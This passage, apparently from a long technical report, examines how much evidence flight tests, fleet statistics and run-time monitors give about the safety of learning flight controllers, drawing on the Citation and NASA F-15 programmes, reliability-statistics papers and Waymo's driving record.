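| Adapt to flap and landing-gear settings | Flight |
| Work at different speeds and altitudes | Simulation |
| Behave consistently in similar conditions | Repeated flights |
| Work without a prior model of the aircraft | Flight |
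| Tolerate uncertainty in the aircraft's characteristics | Simulation |
| Tolerate sensor noise, bias and delay | Comparison of simulation and flight |
| Tolerate changes in tuning settings | Simulation |
| Learn acceptably in turbulence and wind | None |
| Limit steady error, rise time and overshoot | None |
| Keep learning stably in longer manoeuvres | Flight |
| Leave a learning process that engineers can explain | Post-flight analysis |
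| Display critical data in real time | Ground tests and flight |
| Adapt to engine failure | None |
| Give acceptable handling qualities | None |

Some of the 11 checks are weaker than they appear in the list. The simulations of different operating conditions covered three speeds, from 85 to 105 metres per second, but only one altitude. The flights added some variation in altitude. For sensor errors, the team showed that simulated and real flights gave similar responses. This is good evidence that the controller could cope with the Citation's own sensors, but it doesn't show how much worse those sensors could get before the controller failed.

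The check on uncertainty matters most for the project's goal of helping aircraft recover from failures. But the team's search for the worst case could vary the effectiveness of the elevator, ailerons and rudder by only 10% either way. A jammed or missing control surface can change the aircraft far more than that.

The team tested adaptation indirectly by changing the flaps and landing gear. In the August 2023 trials, the pilots set the configuration and trimmed the aircraft before engaging the controller. It tracked roll commands in every configuration, though with slight oscillation at 40 degrees of flap. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) also compare the learned parameters in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*. P differed most between the normal configuration and 40 degrees of flap, which suggests that the controller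 had adapted to the change. However, the comparison included only one trial at 40 degrees and two in the normal configuration, so it gives little idea of how much P varies by chance.

The December trials were a harder test, because the pilots changed the configuration while the controller was learning. It handled a landing gear change once and a change to 15 degrees of flap three times. In two trials the pilots went on to move the flaps to 40 degrees and back, and the team marked both as failures. Konatala and colleagues do not explain why. That same day, the controller had passed with the flaps already at 40 degrees. The order of events may have affected what it learned, but the pilots had also been able to trim the aircraft before the successful trial. The failures therefore don't show that learning was at fault, but they count against the claim that the flights validated adaptation to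 configuration changes in general.

The trials support the claim that this controller can learn to follow rate commands on an intact Citation at about 100 metres per second, but they give much less support for recovery from failures. Flaps and landing gear change the aircraft in ways its designers intended, and about equally on both sides, whereas an engine failure or a jammed aileron is sudden and lopsided, and may remove some of the control the algorithm needs. If the crew switched the controller on only after the failure, it would also need 20 seconds of preset movements before it could help.

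The trials also lacked a comparison with a fixed controller. An ordinary autopilot might have handled 15 degrees of flap equally well. To show that learning kept the aircraft under control, the team could have let a controller learn in the normal configuration, frozen it, and then flown it with the flaps extended.

### A frozen tail surface on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flights tested conditions closer to a real failure and included a comparison without learning. In the first phase, an onboard algorithm measured the F-15's actual stability and control characteristics, but the flight controls did not yet use what the system learned, according to Phelan in Flight International. A network stored the differences between these measurements and the values learned before flight.

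Engineers can study a system's learning at little risk by withholding its output, but then they can't see what happens once the system's own commands shape the data it learns from. One successful roll trial from the Citation flights may be an example. The model's errors began to grow after 30 seconds, probably because of sharp control inputs around the time the controller took over at 20 seconds.

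*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes the second-phase system. A conventional controller adjusted the aircraft's response to match a reference model, which defined the ideal response to the pilot's stick. The neural network added corrections when an error remained.

The learning rule changed each weight according to the size of the error and the input that the weight multiplied. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) explain in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the rule ran 80 times a second and included a damping term to restrain the weights. The rule multiplied this term by the error, so the damping, unlike constant leakage, fell to zero when the error did.

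Engineers chose the network's dead zones by flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in simulation. They set each threshold 20% above the errors they observed.

The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate, so a fault in it could have sent a violent command to the control surfaces. NASA guarded against this with a "floating limiter" in the aircraft's redundant flight computers. The limiter disconnected the experimental system immediately if a command went outside fixed outer limits. Within those limits, a narrower window moved with the network's command. Small, fast changes passed freely, but the limiter slowed large, fast changes when they reached the edge of the window. If the command stayed at the edge, the limiter eventually disconnected the system.

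The limiter allowed large changes if they were slow, because an aircraft with a jammed control surface needs retrimming. It would also have allowed a slow, harmful drift to continue until it reached the outer limits.

The cockpit controls allowed about 450 test configurations. The team cut these to 16 settings, 13 of them with a simulated failure, and flew with the network either adapting or fixed. Engaging everything could take 14 switch and button presses. The control room cleared each selection in advance and confirmed it afterwards, and the pilot had three ways to disengage the system.

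Software simulated the damage, so NASA could undo it at any time. In one group of tests, the flight computer held the left stabilator, one half of the horizontal tail, at its trim position or offset it by a few degrees. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching moment, and measurements showed that moving the stick forward or back caused more roll than pitch.

With the stabilator offset by 4 degrees, the other half of the tail had to move about 3 degrees further, and each aileron nearly 6 degrees, to keep the aircraft balanced. These unusual combinations of movements can overload parts of the structure, so the team flew only where it predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit.

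They had also wanted to run a structural loads model on board as a safety monitor, but it needed too much memory. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would have been unsuitable anyway, because engineers had to adjust the model's limits after flights, and every adjustment to an onboard version would have required new flight software and another round of tests.

Two pilots evaluated the aircraft in close formation, first without a failure, then with a frozen stabilator, and finally with the stabilator frozen and the learning system on. With the system on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make each swing worse. The result was mixed against NASA's goal of improving flying qualities by one full level.

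The evidence also covers fewer conditions than the list of failures suggests. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the three stabilator positions they tested (trim, and offsets of 2 and 4 degrees) made no distinguishable difference to the aircraft's response in formation flight, so for handling qualities they were effectively one test condition. In the 2006 flights, the network also adapted only at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75.

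Another group of failures made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing the feedback to its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that learning improved the stability margins in these tests. This is consistent with the better pitch response in the stabilator tests, but it does not resolve the problem in roll.

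*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes the improved versions of the network that NASA flew next. Emami and colleagues report that engineers changed the network's inputs partly because the original ones were too closely correlated. When two inputs always move together, a network cannot learn their separate effects. Weights of +5 and −4 then have the same effect as a single weight of +1, but if the inputs later separate, the large weights no longer cancel. According to Emami and colleagues, the 2009 results were significantly better than those at the start of the project.

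The oscillations also show why the missing handling-qualities check on the Citation matters. A controller can follow commands well in an automated test and still make the aircraft difficult for a person to fly. Software gave the Citation its commands, so only the controller was adapting, whereas in the F-15 the pilot and the network were both learning to correct the same error.

### Learning from the first seconds of flight

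The Citation and the F-15 were both flying normally before anyone switched on the learning system. Aircraft in NASA's Learn-to-Fly project lacked that advantage because they had to build their models and control themselves from the first seconds of flight.

NASA deliberately made one radio-controlled Learn-to-Fly aircraft unstable, and it probably could not have flown through 20 seconds of preset movements. If a pitch error doubles every two seconds, it grows from 0.1 degrees to more than 100 degrees in 20 seconds. The controller has to act while it is still learning, and its early mistakes can endanger the aircraft.

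Average performance is a poor measure of such a flight because it can hide a dangerous beginning. If the error is 20 degrees for the first five seconds and 1 degree for the next 295, the average is only 1.3 degrees. Testers should report the time taken to gain control and the largest early error separately from performance later in the flight.

They also need to include attempts that ended early. If three of ten launches crashed before the controller had learned enough, tracking data from later in the flights would come only from the other seven. The controller might look excellent in that data and still be unsafe to launch.

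### Making the tests comparable

Engineers can repeat a manoeuvre without carrying over what the system learned the first time if every trial begins with the same parameters. The Citation team therefore reset the controller after each trial. Roll responses in August and December 2023 looked similar when the aircraft was in the same configuration, which is reasonable evidence of repeatability over short periods.

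But with frequent resets, nobody sees how the controller behaves after it has been learning for a long time. The published Citation recordings generally cover a minute or two of learning, so they would not have revealed a gain that takes 21 minutes to drift into instability, as in the earlier example. Engineers could save the parameters at the end of a long flight and start some later trials from them.

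To do this, they need to log more than the parameters that directly affect the commands. Recursive least squares also stores a covariance matrix, which determines how strongly each new measurement changes the model. For example, a one-parameter model with an input of 1 and almost no forgetting corrects about half of the next prediction error if its covariance is 1, but only about 1% if its covariance is 0.01. Two controllers could therefore issue identical commands at the start of a test and then learn at very different speeds. Engineers could not explain the difference or recreate either controller from a log that omits the covariance.

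Freezing a controller's learning helps a team test what it has learned so far without further learning affecting the result. The team could let the controller adapt, freeze it, fly a standard manoeuvre, and then let it resume learning. NASA did something similar after the F-15 flights by putting the network's final weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and studying its response. In flight, the freeze command should be separate from the emergency disconnect, because a frozen controller can still act on a bad model. The Citation's inverted model was already frozen when the controller pitched the aircraft the wrong way.

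Limits on exposure make these experiments safer, but they also affect what the system learns. Smaller test movements put less load on the aircraft but give the algorithm a weaker signal. Testing one axis at a time makes a fault easier to trace but leaves out the coupling between pitch and roll that caused so much trouble on the F-15. A team can start with these restrictions and relax them one by one, resetting the system each time so that earlier learning doesn't obscure the effect of the change.

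Even with resets, a team cannot try every sequence. Five manoeuvres can follow one another in 120 orders. At 15 trials a day, the number the Citation team flew in December 2023, flying each order once would take eight days. Simulation can search the full set for orders that produce unusual parameters or poor control. Flight time is then best spent on the worst of these and on sequences likely in an emergency, such as a long quiet cruise followed by a sudden failure.

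## What a number of safe flights can show

A single test flight can expose a fault or supply data for correcting a simulator. To get statistical evidence from operation, engineers count the failures over a number of flights, hours or miles and use these figures to estimate how often the system will fail in future.

### The bound from failure-free flights

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of a failure, and no flight affects another. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To turn a safe record into a bound, statisticians find the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

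(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher failure rate would make the record even less likely, so they rule out higher rates at 95% confidence.

| Safe flights | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% per flight |
| 21 | 13% per flight |
| 300 | 1% per flight |
| 3,000 | 0.1% per flight |

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A system that never fails would produce 21 safe flights, but so might one that fails on average once in eight flights, and the record isn't enough to distinguish them.

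For large n the bound is close to 3/n, and the same rule works for hours. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need roughly 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

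### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes one fixed version of the system, representative conditions, independent trials and a record that includes every failure. A system that keeps learning doesn't stay fixed, and the effect of this is large enough that it is discussed separately below.

During build-up, a team deliberately flies the gentle test points first and may reach the dangerous ones only a few times, so the test conditions are unrepresentative. If five of 21 flights included a nose-to-nose engagement (an invented figure), the bound for that kind of engagement would be 45%. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating failure probabilities separately for each situation. This makes the mix of conditions explicit but divides a small number of flights into even smaller groups.

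Tests can also be harsher than normal operation, as when a pilot tries to exceed the limits. If a bridge survives an excessive load, that is good evidence that it will survive ordinary ones. This reasoning transfers poorly to software, and a controller that survives a violent manoeuvre may still fail in a gentle one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*: software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

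Flights that share a day's weather, crew and aircraft configuration are not fully independent trials. In the extreme case, all seven of a day's flights would succeed or fail together. Twenty-one flights over three days would then count as only three trials, and the bound would be 63% instead of 13%. Trials also become less independent when the controller carries its parameters from one flight to the next.

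When a safety pilot takes over early and prevents a failure, that failure is missing from the count. Test drivers in driverless cars also take over, and developers analyse each takeover afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed. Engineers can do this for aircraft, but the answer depends on their simulator. A stricter team could count every takeover as a failure. With three takeovers in 21 flights, the bound would rise to about 33%. If the team ignored the takeovers, the bound would stay at 13%, but it would describe the agent and the safety pilot together.

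Automatic safety trips raise the same problem. The number of trips during the X-62A's 21 flights is unpublished, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound for the agents alone.

### One flight per version

If engineers update the system before every flight, each version has one flight behind it, and the bound for each is 95%.

Twenty-one safe flights by 21 versions still bound the average failure rate of those versions at 13%, because for any given average, a run with no failures is most likely when all the versions are equally reliable. But one version can be much worse than the average. If the last one failed on 95% of its flights and the other 20 never failed, the average would be only 4.5%.

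The next version isn't part of that average, so to say anything about it, engineers have to argue that their retraining process reliably produces good versions. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for such arguments. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion about its success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty good updates in a row would give 21/22, leaving a 4.5% chance that the next one is bad. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that all 20 updates are known to be good, and one flight of each can't establish that.

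The same problem applies to an update that fixes a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, though most models of software debugging assume that fixes work. The only way they see to gain confidence that a fix introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time without one appearing.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) concludes that AI makes it harder for testers, and for the executives who decide whether to buy or field a system, to generalise from particular tests. It attributes this to a combination of unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opaque models, huge numbers of parameters, a complex dependence on training data and rapid configuration changes. It recommends involving testers from the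 start of development and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, alongside physical tests.

A controller that learns in flight can partly avoid this problem if every flight starts from the same parameters. Engineers can then treat the starting parameters and the learning rule as one fixed system, and each flight is a fresh trial of it. But the evidence covers only flights of similar length, so short flights provide no evidence that a slowly drifting gain would stay safe on a longer one.

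Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in a footnote to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each time of interest. This takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time between failures would be about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

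Even if developers fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the required level of safety can take impractically long. This approach resembles retraining after each flight. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years because each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the one before.

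Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a real command-and-control system, where each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

They also derived a rule for someone with no prior opinion about a system. After the system has run for some time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for at least as long again before it fails. A thousand safe hours therefore give even odds of at least another thousand, far short of a billion. In their view, better statistics cannot close this gap because the information is missing.

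They did not conclude that the requirement was unreasonable. A rate of one failure in a billion hours still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. Other industries face the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

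Computing power has grown since 1993. Shield AI simulates millions of dogfights a day. If each lasted five minutes (an invented figure), a million a day would total 83,000 hours, and reaching 3 billion hours would take about a century. With 100 times the computing power, it would take a year. But those hours would measure only how often the controller fails in the simulator. To apply the result to an aircraft, engineers would need to know that nothing missing from the simulator causes a failure more than once in a billion hours, and no feasible number of flights could establish that.

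Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no complex software has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Run-time assurance takes a similar approach. A team could show that a backup controller fails on fewer than one in 10,000 interventions by running about 30,000 without a failure on a hardware test rig.

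Engineers can then multiply the backup's failure rate by the rate at which the main controller needs the backup, but only if failures of the two are independent. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming this, citing an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Knight and Leveson found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Situations that a learned controller handles badly, such as unusual damage or a faulty sensor, may also be the ones in which the backup fails.

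### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars provide the largest practical test of these arguments. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the failure-free formula to the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By then, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

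By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That almost meets a requirement that seemed out of reach ten years earlier, but the requirement assumes that nobody dies. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the three months to June, and at that rate it would need about 55 years to drive 11 billion. Detecting a much larger improvement would take fewer miles, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company still has too few to analyse fatal crashes separately.

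Injuries are common enough to allow a clear comparison. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than that. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The comparison depends heavily on how Waymo constructs that benchmark, which excludes freeways and adjusts for unreported crashes.

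An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general finding. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But Clubic notes that in Austin their crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. A good average can therefore hide a place where the system does no better than people.

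The miles also come from changing conditions. Waymo writes that its operating environment "changed substantially" between two recent analyses, as it expanded into airports and other complex areas. The total also combines miles from every software version the fleet used. IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

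A large enough fleet can produce useful evidence about each software version. Suppose a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter changed its software every month (an invented interval). Each version would drive about 17 million miles. Over that distance, there would be about 63 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and about 11 at Waymo's reported rate, so a version that had lost most of its advantage over human drivers would stand out. But human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance, so a month without a death would show almost nothing about a version's risk of fatal crashes.

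No learning flight controller has a comparable record, and the standard for aircraft is much stricter. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's total mileage amounts to about 11 million hours of driving. Showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take nearly 280 times as many hours, all without a failure.

### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The failure-free formula leaves out what engineers knew before the first flight. They may have analysed the design, proved some of its properties and run it through millions of simulations. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can use this evidence to set a prior belief about the failure rate, then update that belief after each result.

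The chance of failure estimated from a number of safe flights can depend heavily on the prior. After 21 safe flights, an assessor who uses Littlewood and Strigini's rule for complete ignorance, with flights in place of hours, would put the chance of failure on the next flight at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Someone with a more favourable prior would get a lower figure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that any choice of prior curve is questionable when there are few or no recorded failures.

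Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, possibly only one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this version cannot fail in the conditions it will meet". The method then assumes the worst about the remaining 10%.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the version cannot fail, and suppose that if it can fail, it does so with chance x on each flight. After n safe flights, the chance of failure on the next one is

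(1 − θ) x (1 − x)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that gives the highest chance of failure on the next flight. Before any flights, that value is x = 1, a version certain to fail, and the chance is 10%. Twenty-one safe flights rule that case out. A very small x is consistent with those flights but adds little risk to the next one. The worst value is now about one failure in 21 flights, which gives a chance of about 0.18%.

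| Prior confidence that the version cannot fail | Before flying | After 1 safe flight | After 21 safe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% | 0.18% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.017% |

Each figure is the worst-case chance of failure on the next flight. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases of this kind for the chance that software will keep running without failure.

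The earlier 13% is the highest failure rate that the flights do not rule out, whereas the 0.18% is the probability that the next flight fails, given the assessor's beliefs, so the two are not directly comparable. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that these two ideas of confidence have radically different meanings. It is fairer to compare the 0.18% with the 4.5% from complete ignorance, which shows that most of the improvement comes from the prior. If the assessor has no confidence at all that the version cannot fail, the method gives no useful limit, however many flights go well.

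The main question is therefore whether anyone can justify 90% confidence that the system cannot fail. For a large neural network, "cannot fail" is a very strong claim that simulation alone can hardly support. The claim is more plausible for a simple component. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which is simple enough that an assessor might be 70% confident it contains no faults.

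In an aircraft, the backup controller is a better candidate than the network it supervises. It also stays the same when the network changes, so its record can continue to grow. However, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that as a machine-learning core evolves, so does the set of failures that the safety system must handle. An unchanged backup that corrected every mistake the old version made may therefore be unable to correct the new version's mistakes.

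Even with a strong prior, safe flights cannot practically demonstrate that a system meets the billion-hour standard. With 90% prior confidence, it would take about 39 million safe flights to reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next flight to one in a billion.

### Growing confidence, and carrying it to a new version

Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and colleagues have studied how to use this kind of reasoning when a system enters service before anyone can prove it is safe enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. Operators limit use at first to keep the total risk small. Safe operation then raises the worst-case estimate of future reliability, which justifies somewhat wider use.

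In the 90% example, the worst-case chance of a failure is 10% before the first flight, so a test team could start in empty airspace with a safety pilot. After 20 safe flights, the worst-case chance of at least one failure in the next 20 is about 2.6%. After 200 safe flights, the chance for the next 20 is below 0.4%. The team could relax its restrictions as the risk falls.

All of this assumes a fixed version, unchanged conditions, independent flights and a complete record of failures. Relaxing the restrictions can change the conditions, since a version that flew safely in empty airspace has not been tested in traffic. If the original 90% was too optimistic, the early stages will be more dangerous than calculated.

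After an update, it is unclear how much of this confidence applies to the new version. If none of the flight record applies, the worst-case chance of failure goes from 0.18% back to 10%, even with the same 90% prior confidence. The update may also invalidate the analysis and simulation behind the 90%, which would raise the risk further.

Engineers can carry evidence forward if they have reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. The risk of a failure on its first flight can then be no higher than

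old version's risk + chance that the update made things worse

If the limit for the old version is 0.18% and the team is 90% confident that the update did no harm, the limit for the updated version is 10.2%. At 99% confidence it is 1.2%, and at 99.9% it is 0.28%. Even a small doubt about the update can raise the limit far above the old version's, so a team would usually gain more by checking the update than by flying the old version for longer.

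Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, whose work the 2026 paper also summarises, developed more detailed methods for evolving road vehicles. These methods assume that a change was an improvement, and use safe operation before it to support claims about safety after it. The earlier evidence is especially helpful when the new version has little operating experience.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for a related problem, a vehicle moving to new operating conditions. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in a reliability claim and 90% confidence that the vehicle will do no worse in the new conditions, which involve fewer adverse situations. With 200 safe trials in the new conditions and none in the old, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe trials from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%. More trials from the old conditions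 would hardly help, because part of the remaining doubt is whether they are relevant.

The "no worse" assumption is hard to support for a retrained network. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements can build trust, but only if each version runs long enough to provide a convincing record and the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. Nightly retraining meets neither condition. Engineers have a stronger case if the update can change only a few parameters within tested ranges and the monitor and backup stay the same.

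### What a few live flights are good at

A short campaign is good at finding faults that occur often. If a fault appears on one flight in ten, 21 flights have an 89% chance of revealing it. For a fault that appears on one flight in 1,000, the chance is only 2%.

Many differences between a simulator and an aircraft appear on almost every flight, so a team can find them quickly. They include effects missing from the model, such as an actuator that overshoots, and integration faults, such as a sensor reading that arrives too late. Human reactions also show up early, as when the missile-evading agent's left turn made the crew float in their seats.

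Live tests can also measure events that are common but not catastrophic. Suppose safety pilots took control 12 times in 40 hours with one version and 3 times in 40 hours with the next (invented figures). If the versions were equally good, a drop this large would happen only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, provided both versions flew similar tests with equally cautious pilots.

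*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) shows how to use such counts in a safety assessment. In one example, a mechanism must disengage a machine-learning perception system on demand. Flight tests provide the initial estimate of how reliably it does so. Demands are frequent enough to count, so engineers can update the estimate with each demand in service and recalculate the overall risk from the result.

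Live tests provide the strongest evidence when they refute a claim. Suppose a developer claims fewer than one failure in a billion hours and the system fails within 100 hours. If the claim were true, the chance of a failure that early would be at most one in 10 million. Engineers can reject the claim after that one failure, whereas 100 safe hours would barely have supported it. Butler and Finelli make the same point about experiments on ultra-reliable software, which can disprove a reliability model but never prove it.

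A refutation can also apply to later versions of the system. If a flight shows that the simulator misrepresents an actuator, the error affects every agent trained in that simulator until someone corrects it.

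## Monitoring during tests and in service

A short flight campaign is unlikely to find rare faults, and a system that keeps learning can develop new ones afterward, so engineers have to keep checking it during later tests and in service.

A monitor measures something and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its expected range. Run-time assurance includes a monitor but can also change the aircraft's commands. If a heading estimate looks wrong, a monitor alone might turn on a light in the control room, while run-time assurance might switch the aircraft to a backup controller. A false alarm would distract the control room staff in the first case, but would change the aircraft's path in the second.

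### What a monitor can observe

| What it observes | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A camera image is darker than any in the training data | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Outputs | The estimated runway position jumps 50 metres between two images | Errors that are steady and plausible |
| Learned parameters | A gain reaches 12, the top of its tested range | Faults that occur with every parameter in range |
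| Trends across a fleet | Pilots disconnect the system 30% more often than last month | Events too rare to count |

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation as things to monitor during operation. This section groups checks on the internal representation with output monitors because both are used to detect signs that the network has processed an input badly. EASA's list does not include parameter changes, which do not occur in a system that has stopped learning.

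A parameter monitor can give early warning of the slow drift described earlier, in which a gain rose for 21.5 minutes before the control loop became unstable. An alarm set at a gain of 12 would sound after 9.6 minutes, while the tracking error was still improving. But correct learning also changes parameters. If an elevator loses half its effect, the estimate of that effect should halve too, and a monitor with narrow limits would raise a false alarm. An estimate with a physically impossible sign is a clearer reason for an alarm.

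A fleet monitor can detect changes that are too small to see on one aircraft. Suppose pilots disconnect a system twice per 1,000 hours, and 200 aircraft each fly 250 hours a month (invented figures). One aircraft would average about one disconnection every two months, so a 30% increase would go unnoticed. Across the fleet, the monthly total would rise from about 100 to 130, which is unlikely to be chance. But if each aircraft learns separately, the fleet contains 200 different versions of the system. The rate on one aircraft could rise tenfold and add only four or five disconnections to the monthly total, so engineers also need to compare aircraft with one another.

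### An alert for test pilots

The designer of a monitor has to decide how abnormal a measurement must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal calibration uses past examples to set this threshold so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of similar cases in future.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an alert for pilots testing an aircraft whose characteristics are uncertain. All the flights were simulated, using an aircraft model from members of the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In each, the simulated pilot commanded the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The simulator varied the aircraft's characteristics at random until it had produced 50 unsafe flights.

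The alert should sound at least 0.25 seconds before the limit. The monitor takes the last three readings of the aircraft's motion and control surfaces, 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear formula to predict the readings 0.25 seconds ahead. It then compares the prediction with examples from earlier flights:

score = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)²

A low score indicates danger. For example, a prediction 1 unit from an unsafe example and 3 units from a safe one scores 1 − 9 = −8.

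To set the threshold, Feldman and colleagues scored each of the 50 unsafe examples by comparing it with the others, then sorted the scores from lowest to highest. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th score. If a new unsafe flight resembles the other 50, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls above the 46th score, and so triggers no alert, is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8%.

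The pilot can also watch a risk figure between 0 and 1, and abort when it exceeds the chosen miss rate. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar idea for a learned aviation system, in which a crew of safety observers receives confidence measures calculated during operation.

The guarantee limits missed alerts on unsafe flights but not false alarms, so a monitor that sounded continuously would satisfy it. The number of unsafe flights available as examples also limits how low the guaranteed miss rate can be. With 50, the bound cannot be lower than 1 in 51, or about 2%. A bound of 0.1% would take 999, which a simulator can produce but a flight-test team could not.

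Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of data and tested each on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen bound. At the same miss rate, the method raised fewer false alarms than an alert based on the current sideways acceleration, and fewer than two versions of the method without the prediction step. It did not beat a simpler alert based on the predicted sideways acceleration. That alert requires knowing the exact safety limit, whereas the general method is meant for hazards that no single measurement captures. The study did not test such a hazard, so it is stronger evidence for predicting ahead than for the general method.

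A quarter of a second is also very little warning, because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. An earlier alert would require predicting further ahead, which would probably be less accurate. The simulated pilot followed a fixed sequence and never reacted to an alert, so the study does not show whether a real pilot could recover in time.

### What learning does to the calibration

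The guarantee requires the new flight to be exchangeable with the flights used for calibration, meaning that shuffling the flights would not change their joint probability. Learning breaks this condition because the updated system flies differently and so produces different data.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car and a pedestrian. Engineers measure how pedestrians behave near a cautious car and use the measurements to calculate a safe distance. They then let the car drive more assertively, but pedestrians respond differently to it, so the measurements no longer describe their behaviour. The same could happen when a retrained dogfighting agent provokes new manoeuvres from a human opponent.

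*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that each version of a system depends on past data and also influences which data the system collects next, so the examples are not independent. Adding more examples alone doesn't restore the guarantee.

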